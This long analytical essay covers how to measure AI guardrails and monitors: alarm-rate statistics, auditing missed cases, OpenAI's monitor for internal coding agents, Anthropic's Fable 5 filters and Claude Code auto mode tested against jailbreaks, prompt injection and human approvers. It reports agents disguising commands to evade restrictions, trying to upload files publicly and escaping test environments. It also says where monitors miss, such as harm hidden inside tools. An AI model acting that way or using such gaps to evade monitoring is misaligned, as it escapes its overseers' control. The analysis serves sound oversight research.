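Developers will want to train the guardrail on the attacks that red-teamers find, but those attacks then no longer test how it handles new ones. For an automated test in 2025, Sharma and colleagues took 5,681 attack prompts from a larger collection, keeping those whose techniques were absent from the augmented training data. The system refused over 95% of them. Its thresholds had been chosen to catch as many attacks as possible in the full collection, so the figure may be slightly too high. In Clymer and colleagues' example, red-team results are added to the training data only through the same rapid patching that real attacks would trigger, so the test also covers the patching.

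The classifier is also only one part of the system users interact with. One report on the 2025 prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this error. Any later change to the surrounding software, the thresholds or the guarded model could introduce a new weakness, so hours spent red-teaming the old version don't count towards the new one.

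Finding a universal jailbreak might take one person hundreds of hours, but copying a published one could take minutes. Publication would therefore cut the evasion time in the risk model to almost nothing for every attacker. Because of this, Clymer and colleagues have red-teamers keep working after release, with a budget to look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough.

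The three months come from example settings in which an attack takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and that the argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause the harm. In such cases the developer has to stop the first successful attempts, and a record of how long red-teamers took to succeed is little evidence that it can.

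## Records from deployed systems: alarm counts, unseen misses and drift

A red-teaming campaign ends after weeks or months, but a guardrail in use produces new evidence every day. Most of this evidence is alarm counts, which are not error rates.

### What an alarm count implies about the base rate

Every alarm comes either from a harmful case that the guardrail detected or from a harmless case that it wrongly flagged. With base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the share of all cases that raise an alarm is

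alarm rate = πd + (1 − π)f

An operator who has measured d and f on a test set can solve this for the base rate. Writing a for the alarm rate and subtracting f from both sides gives a − f = π(d − f), so

π = (a − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

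The estimate works well when harm is common. If 10% of cases raise an alarm and the guardrail detects 95% of harm, a false-positive rate of 1% implies a base rate of 9.57%, and a rate of 1.05% implies 9.53%. When harm is rare, the same change in the false-positive rate can reduce the estimate to zero. The table assumes 95% detection and an alarm rate of 1.05%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Implied base rate | Harmful cases per million |
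|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.58% | 5,800 |
| 0.9% | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 1.0% | 0.05% | 530 |
| 1.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1% | −0.05% | impossible |

The detection rate matters much less here. With a false-positive rate of 1%, assuming 50% detection instead of 95% only doubles the implied base rate, from 0.05% to 0.10%.

Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 harmless cases. These have to resemble live traffic, because a threshold often behaves differently there than in testing. An operator looking for rare harm will usually learn more by reading some of the alarms. Suppose a million requests produce 10,500 alarms, and reviewers read a random 500 of them and find 24 harmful requests. The operator can then estimate that the guardrail caught about 500 harmful requests (95% interval: 340 to 740), without knowing its false-positive rate.

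### Misses among the cases nobody reads

Those 500 catches are compatible with very different numbers of misses. If the guardrail detects 95% of harmful requests, it missed about 26. If it detects 10%, it missed 4,500. The operator sees the same alarms either way, so reading all 10,500 of them wouldn't reveal the number of misses. Retraining the guardrail on reviewed alarms doesn't solve the problem either, because it already catches every harmful example among them.

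The most direct remedy is to read a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. If one in 10,000 of these cases is a miss, reviewers have to read 10,000 on average to find one, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading 30,000 cases at 12 an hour takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If reviewers overlook 30% of the misses they read, as people did with rare targets in the visual search experiments, they need to read about 43,000 cases for the same chance. To estimate the miss rate to within about half its value, they need to find roughly 15 misses, which takes about 150,000 readings even if they overlook none.

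An audit that finds no misses can also be weak evidence of a high detection rate. In the base-rate example, the guardrail caught 95 harmful requests in a million. If auditors read 30,000 passed requests and found no misses, the guardrail could still have missed up to about 100 in the same million, so its detection rate could be as low as 49%.

A stronger language model could screen the 30,000 cases first. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, people would have about 150 cases to check, which would take 13 hours instead of 2,500. The audit would find only the misses that the stronger model flagged.

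### Choosing which cases to read

Reviewers can find more misses per hour by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a guardrail passes 990,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and 60 of the harmful ones are among the 9,900 with the highest scores. Reading 3,000 of those 9,900 would turn up about 18 misses. Reading 3,000 of the other 980,100 would probably turn up none, and reading 6,000 chosen at random from the whole set would turn up 0.6 on average.

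To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to weight each one found by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. Each sampled request represents 3.3 requests in the high-scoring group and 327 in the low-scoring group. The 18 misses found in the high-scoring group therefore suggest a total of about 60 there, but finding none in the low-scoring group is compatible with as many as 980. Sampling by score is useful for collecting examples of misses, but it is a poor way to show that few remain. It works worst for detectors like those Biswas tested, some of which gave missed attacks even lower scores than harmless documents.

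Signals other than the guardrail's score can also help reviewers find misses. OpenAI has language models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain problems. That helps with common problems, but rare ones still take a lot of reading to find. If the signal raised the share of misses from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, reviewers would still have to read 5,000 conversations on average to find each miss.

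Planting test cases avoids the search. The operator sends known harmful cases through the live system and counts how many raise an alarm. If 285 of 300 do, the detection rate for cases of that kind is 95%, with an interval of 92% to 97%. Planted cases also reveal faults outside the classifier, such as a product that never sends its traffic to the guardrail, but they can't show how the guardrail handles a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

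### Comparing a monitor with independent reports

Users, employees and outside researchers sometimes report harm without knowing whether the guardrail flagged it. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals from two overlapping samples, and operators can apply it to these reports. If the monitor finds n₁ real incidents, other people report n₂, and m incidents are on both lists, the estimated total is

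N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a monitor finds 80 incidents, employees report 25, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the 25 incidents employees reported, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 85 different incidents, so about 15 are on neither list. With only 25 reports, the interval for the monitor's detection rate runs from 61% to 91%, which gives a total between 88 and 131.

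The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to catch an incident whether or not employees notice it. This is often false. Suppose there were 300 further incidents too subtle for the monitor or any employee to notice. The counts would still be 80, 25 and 20, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 400. The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor stops the actions it catches, employees never see their effects and report mainly the ones it missed, which makes the overlap small.

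Shared blind spots seem the more likely problem for AI monitors, because blatant misconduct is easier to detect by any method. An operator can reduce shared blind spots by choosing a second source that works differently. For example, records of which files were deleted or which accounts were billed don't depend on how innocent a conversation looked.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

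In March 2026 OpenAI reported results from a monitor that checks coding agents used inside the company. The monitor uses the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each run, including the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. The misconduct it found included agents disguising commands to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet.

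These counts are good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms at the moderate level. If there were 20 million trajectories, then even if all 1,000 moderate alerts were wrong, the false-positive rate at that level was only 0.005%, far lower than most of the benchmark results described earlier. A team of reviewers could easily read all of these alerts.

Alert counts are much weaker evidence about serious misconduct. With no top-level alerts in 20 million independent trajectories, the 3/n rule puts the alert rate below about one in 6.7 million. The limit on incidents also depends on the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor catches half of the most serious incidents, there were probably no more than about six, but if it catches 1% of them, there could have been 300. The detection rate on clumsier misconduct isn't a safe substitute for the rate on serious incidents, because an agent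 that hid its intentions well enough to do serious damage might also be one of the hardest to catch.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently. A capture–recapture analysis would therefore estimate zero misses, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With ten reports, the monitor's detection rate could still be as low as 74%, even if the two sources were independent.

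Coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. In 20 million trajectories, the remaining 0.1% is 20,000, and these may well differ from the monitored ones. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outsiders estimated how much of OpenAI's agent activity the company monitored.

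The March counts describe the agents of that time. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the following summer, models from several companies, including OpenAI, were found to have escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a layered system, from probes that read the model's internal activity to an agent that investigates suspicious cases. OpenAI evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The audits matter most for unseen misses, because the recorded incidents have already been found.

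### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The company had tuned them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

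The alarm rate here is measured per session. If a session had 20 requests and alarms were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. Most of these alarms were probably on legitimate work. If the true rate was close to 5% and one session in 1,000 was harmful, at most 2% of the flagged sessions were harmful, even if every harmful session was flagged.

An average of 5% doesn't show how often a particular user hits the filter. It is also consistent with 4% of users hitting it in every session and everyone else in 1% of sessions. Some users did report hitting it about that often. Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, said that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under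 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The greeting may not have been the cause, because the filters also check stored memory and other material the user didn't type.

Benchmark testers also triggered the filters more often than the average user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters sent to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the filters diverted about 15% of them, at least three times the share of ordinary sessions.

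Anthropic hid from users a further set of safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic's description, quoted by Willison (2026), says these safeguards reduce the model's effectiveness without switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would be affected, but they probably sent more, which would lower that figure. WinBuzzer (2026) reported on 11 June that Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguards visible after complaints. Hiding an alarm removes a source of evidence about it, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

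Later that month Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% is a detection rate for one known technique, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the classifier adds. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the filter reroutes. Blocking this technique may therefore have prevented little harm.

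The next two changes loosened the filters. At launch, Fable 5 had blocked almost all biology queries. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in testing. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code.

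By the alarm-rate identity, such a drop can come from fewer false alarms, less harm or more misses. The September drop had an additional cause, because Anthropic had decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. This took some requests out of the filter's scope, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic nevertheless describes the change in the announcement's summary as 60% fewer false positives. The August change is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic first described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related switches, and in September as a fall in alarms on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It says it verified that the retrained classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it publishes no detection rate from before or after the change.

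False-positive rates also depend on how the term is defined. Anthropic uses it for alarms on content outside the filter's scope, and much legitimate virology is inside that scope. When a vaccine researcher's question is sent to a weaker model, the alarm may be correct by this definition and false by the one used in the earlier cost calculations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, distillation and the development of language models as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. It invites users to report wrong blocks, which helps to count false alarms but not misses.

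To find misses, Anthropic needs records of requests that passed. It began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. This gives auditors a month to re-examine requests using a better classifier or newly discovered attack patterns. From September, eligible business customers could use the model without Anthropic retaining their data. The company is also introducing a system in which customers store the records and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects private conversations, but an audit of misses may then depend on thousands of customers rather than on Anthropic alone.

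In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, chief executive Amodei (2026) gives the misuse classifiers as the reason. He writes, in the passage quoted by Johnson, that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that existing models stayed available. They include Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, whose filters still reroute many cybersecurity and biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The quoted passage gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell. The reasoning fits the threshold rule, since a miss does more harm when the model can give an attacker more help.

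### Telling one kind of drift from another

The Fable 5 record covers less than six months, and in that time Anthropic changed the filters, the model and the rules about what to block. Drift is a change over time that alters a guardrail's error rates at a fixed threshold. In an alarm count, a shift in the base rate can look like drift even though it changes neither error rate.

| What changes | Main effect | What reveals it |
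|---|---|---|
| New legitimate users or uses | false-positive rate | more false alarms in one product, language or customer group |
| Base rate | precision | more or fewer confirmed alarms, with steady results on fixed test cases |
| Guarded model | either error rate | different scores when the old and new models get the same requests |
| Guardrail | either error rate | different decisions when both versions score the same stored cases |
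| Attackers' methods | detection rate | audits of passed cases, outside reports and fresh red-teaming |

Alarm counts respond strongly to some of these changes and barely to others. In the base-rate example, a million requests a day produce 10,094 alarms. If new users raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, the count rises by about 1,000, which the operator will notice at once. If attackers learn to evade the guardrail and its detection rate drops from 95% to 3%, the count falls by only 92. A daily count of this size typically varies by about 100 by chance, so the guardrail could fail almost completely without a visible change in the number of alarms.

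Reviewers who read enough of the alarms would notice that confirmed alarms had fallen from 95 a day to three, but the attackers might have left. If the guardrail no longer catches planted examples of old attacks, something in the software has probably changed. If it still catches them, either there is less harm or attackers have found a new method, and the operator has to check the cases the guardrail passed to find out which.

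### A re-testing routine

How often to repeat each test depends on how much traffic there is and how fast it changes. A reasonable starting point for a large service would be:

1. Every day, compare the alarm rate in each product, language and large customer group with its usual range.
2. Every week, read a random sample of alarms, and send planted harmful cases through the live system.
3. Every month, audit passed cases, mostly high-scoring ones but with some from every score range, and compare the results with outside reports.
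4. Before changing the model, the guardrail or the software around them, rerun a fixed test set and recalibrate the threshold on recent harmless traffic.
5. Every few months, and after any serious miss, commission new red-teaming and add what it finds to the planted cases.

For step 4, the operator can also run a new guardrail on live traffic without acting on its alarms, while the old one stays in force. If the two disagree on 400 of 100,000 requests, reviewers need to read only those 400 to learn how many more harmful requests the new version catches and how many more false alarms it raises, because both versions gave the same result on the other 99,600. This review won't find harmful requests that both versions miss.

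The daily check can also produce false alarms. If an operator compares 20 groups with their usual range every day and investigates any that are more than three standard deviations away, chance alone will trigger about 20 investigations a year. The number will be higher if the operator calculates the usual range as though alarms were independent, since one customer's new project can set off hundreds in an afternoon. Basing the range on past variation between days, with separate figures for weekends, avoids most of these extra investigations.

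## Comparisons with and without a monitor: the case of Claude Code's auto mode

A count of blocked actions doesn't show how much harm a monitor prevented, because something else might have stopped the same actions. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands and a monitor blocks 890 of them. If the alternative is no check at all, the monitor stops 890 commands that would have run. If the alternative is a person who refuses 136 of the 1,000, the monitor stops 754 more. If the alternative is a careful reviewer who refuses 950, replacing that reviewer with the monitor lets 60 more commands through.

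The figures of 890 and 136 are close to those an experiment found for auto mode and ordinary users of Claude Code. Auto mode is a useful case because Anthropic and several outside groups have tested it, and some tests compare it with no check or with human approval.

### What auto mode checks

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files, search code and edit files inside the project folder without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the two-stage classifier described earlier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into allowing a bad action, and removes the tool output because it may contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans that output and warns the agent about anything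 suspicious.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Previously, Claude Code asked users to approve commands unless they had turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Without auto mode, then, some users would review commands themselves and others would have no check at all.

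### Miss rates from 0% to 81%

Anthropic tested the original classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its own employees' sessions and on synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests that leave some doubt about what the user has authorised. Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, inserted failures into real coding sessions in a pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions in web pages and tool output could hijack the agent.

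| Test | Date and version | Cases | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions (Anthropic) | by April 2026, classifier on Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% false positives (0.3% to 0.5%) |
| Employees' overeager agents (Anthropic) | as above | 52 real actions | 17% missed (9% to 30%) |
| Sending private data out (Anthropic) | as above | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% missed (4.4% to 7.3%) |
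| AmPermBench (Ji and colleagues) | April 2026, agent on Sonnet 4.6 | 142 unsafe actions | 81% missed (74% to 87%) |
| Inserted attacks (Apollo Research) | published July and August 2026, version not given | number not given | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
| Prompt injection (Trajectory Labs) | July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded (0% to 4%) |

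The 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set and might be harder to catch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Permission is seldom in doubt when an agent sends passwords to an unknown address, which probably explains the lower miss rate on synthetic attempts at data theft.

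AmPermBench is almost entirely about permission. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a particular ticket, and the simulated cluster also contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. Across all tasks, the agent attempted 142 unsafe changes and auto mode allowed 115.

Of those 115 misses, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, so they never reached the classifier. The benchmark keeps its lists of jobs and stored objects in that folder, and an agent that can't find the usual command may edit the list instead. Such edits made up 36.8% of all 253 changes, safe and unsafe. Anthropic exempts them because users can review them through version control. That reason is stronger for ordinary source code than for a file that controls a running system. The share of harm missed this way therefore probably varies a lot between projects.

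The other 64 misses were unsafe actions that the classifier checked and allowed. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones, so across all tasks combined it did no better than chance. Results differed between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe changes and 6 of 57 safe ones. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe changes, and without that task the overall miss rate would have been 64%.

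Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their labels are also somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus judged each action, and a human checker disagreed in 6 of 50 cases, or 12%. Reversing those six labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, but if 12% of all 253 labels were wrong, about 30 would need to be reversed.

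In Apollo's test, the benefits of changing the classifier partly carried over to new attacks. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate on that set was 12%, the new one would be about 8%. The published fall from 12% to 7% combines both sets, so it partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic does not report how the changes affected the false-positive rate.

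Trajectory Labs' 0% measures the agent and auto mode together, because an attack also fails if the agent ignores the hostile instruction. It is therefore not the classifier's miss rate. With no successes in 720 attempts, the 3/n rule would put the attack success rate below about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent, but the rate could be as high as 4% if only the 72 scenarios were.

### Auto mode against 1,053 human approvers

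In the most direct comparison with people, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under test.

Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the other counts can be found by subtraction.

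| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

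The experiment is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate in normal use. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 99% of the commands were safe. In the experiment, every tester faced at least one command that they should have refused.

The size of the advantage is less certain outside the experiment. Testers had no real project at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone whose agent is about to delete a real database. They probably missed more dangerous commands because such commands were rare, as in the visual search experiments, but they are rare in normal coding too. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who approved quickly from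 the start.

Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the experiment used. If there were only 50, and auto mode made nearly the same decision each time it checked a given command, the interval around its 89% would run from about 77% to 95%. Even 77% is far above the testers' rate. That uncertainty matters more when comparing auto mode with a careful reviewer.

A larger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report false alarms, either how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Other data suggest that auto mode's result doesn't come from indiscriminate blocking. It blocked 0.4% of employees' ordinary actions, while users refuse about 3% of prompts in normal use. If those rates held for the same actions, auto mode would catch more of the dangerous ones with fewer refusals than the typical user, so it would be better however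 one weighs false alarms against missed dangers. But the two rates come from different sets of actions, and a user may refuse a safe command because they want something else done.

The result also provides little evidence about people who read every command closely. Anthropic concedes in its original article on auto mode that the feature is arguably a step backwards for them, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. On the commands in this experiment, a reviewer would have to catch more than 89% to beat auto mode.

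A lower miss rate per command may not mean less harm per week, because users give auto mode more to do. Testers let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as auto mode, so auto mode would let through the same number if the agent attempted 7.8 times as many. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Total work has probably grown much less than that, because users of the previous default also resumed work after each interruption. An estimate of harm prevented still has to include the additional actions as well as the miss rate.

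Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report of a successful attack on Claude Code with auto mode running.

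### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

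These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and the systems flag 63 sessions with serious harm in each group. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode has prevented no serious harm. Longer sessions might be flagged more often simply because they contain more actions. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions, so readers can't check for this effect.

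The two groups also do different work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when changing live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews other people's code. If many users behave like this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, even if the people doing it are unusually careful. The bias could also go the other way, because auto mode users leave agents running for hours, which gives the agents more opportunities to do damage.

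A randomised trial would remove these differences. Anthropic could assign the default mode at random to new users, then look for harm in the same way in both groups. If one session in 10,000 caused serious harm under manual approval and auto mode halved that rate, the trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparisons without random assignment have probably become harder to interpret since auto mode became the default, because a larger share of the people still using manual approval have deliberately chosen it.

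### Denials in 10% of sessions

Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained an auto mode denial. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks, and Anthropic's announcement repeats the point. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If a session contains 26 checked actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

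1 − 0.996²⁶ = 9.9%

Gusto's sessions may contain fewer than 26 checked actions, and its false-positive rate may differ from the rate for Anthropic's employees. With six checked actions per session, false alarms would affect only 2.4% of sessions. If false alarms came in groups of three, they would affect about 3.5% of sessions with 26 checked actions. In either case, most of the 10% would need another explanation, such as correct denials or a higher false-positive rate on Gusto's work, and the 10% figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

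Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. As a rough estimate, if 0.01% of checked actions were such attempts, about one in 400 sessions with 26 checked actions would contain one. This excludes honest mistakes and overeager deletions, which auto mode is also meant to stop and which are probably more common.

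Gusto could settle the question by reading a random sample of the sessions with denials. Vorwerck quotes a Gusto engineer who found that the denials made sense when they occurred. This is more relevant than the 10% figure because the engineer looked at the actions, but it is one user's impression.

Anthropic's examples from its own offices are more specific. In one, an agent was about to stop processes across roughly 2,000 running units on a computing cluster and delete training jobs using hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This shows that auto mode can prevent serious damage when the alternative is no check, but a user approving commands manually might or might not have noticed the danger.

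### The same tasks with and without an approver

Ji and colleagues ran AmPermBench twice, once with auto mode and once with no permission checks. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) without it. Each task was run only once in each condition, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

The breakdown by task gives another reason for caution. Safe completions rose from 14 to 19 in the tasks about restarting services, fell by one in the tasks about deleting files and did not change elsewhere. In the service tasks, Ji and colleagues counted only one correct block and 13 false ones. One correct block can't directly account for five more safe completions, although they credit the classifier with blocking unauthorised restarts. Most of the rise probably came from variation between runs or from indirect effects on the agent's behaviour.

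Larger studies appeared in October 2026. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic approvers, including auto mode, with no approval. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran six coding agents with approval prompts turned off, and again with a separate language model answering the prompts. The table also includes Trajectory Labs' results and a set of browser attacks reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

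| Comparison | Harm or attack success without approver | With approver | Work done without approver | With approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, risky coding tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 19.7% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| Auto mode, harm hidden inside tools (Wu and colleagues) | 71.6% | 62.7% | 17.6% | 7.8% |
| Auto mode, prompt injection (Trajectory Labs) | 0.09% | 0% | not given | not given |
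| Auto mode, browser attacks on Opus 5 (The Decoder) | 3.7% | 0% | not given | not given |
| OpenAI's Auto-review, prompt injection (Trajectory Labs) | 19.0% | 5.8% | not given | not given |
| Separate model as approver, six agents (Zhu and colleagues) | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Separate model as approver, Claude Code only (Zhu and colleagues) | 100% | 43.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

"Work done" means tasks completed without harm in Wu and colleagues' study, and checks of the user's legitimate requirements in Zhu and colleagues'.

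On Wu and colleagues' risky coding tasks, runs with auto mode had 4.9 fewer harmful outcomes and 13.4 fewer safe completions per 100 tasks than runs without approval, or 2.7 safe completions lost for each harmful outcome avoided. The interval for the harm rate was 16.6% to 23.1% without approval and 12.2% to 18.0% with auto mode. These intervals overlap, but if the runs are treated as separate samples, the interval for the difference is about 0.5 to 9 percentage points, so auto mode probably reduced harm, though perhaps by very little.

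The comparison doesn't isolate auto mode completely, because the agent without approval ran in the benchmark's own software, while auto mode ran in Claude Code. Wu and colleagues also tested a system inside Claude Code that blocks nothing but shows the agent what each command changed. With that system, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm and 54.1% were completed safely, which suggests that the change of software doesn't explain most of the difference. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so the experiment tests auto mode's rules and design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

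The tests with hidden harm show a limit of that design. In 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the key command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe versions. It could not tell them apart because it judges the request and the command, which are identical in each pair.

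Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, judges the observed effects, and then decides whether to keep them. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0% of the safe twins. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent and approver model, the harm rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The researchers built both Caper and this set of tasks, and no attacker adapted to Caper, so the gain in ordinary use could be much smaller. The safe twins are still a useful check for any monitor, because a monitor can't do well on them just by blocking more commands.

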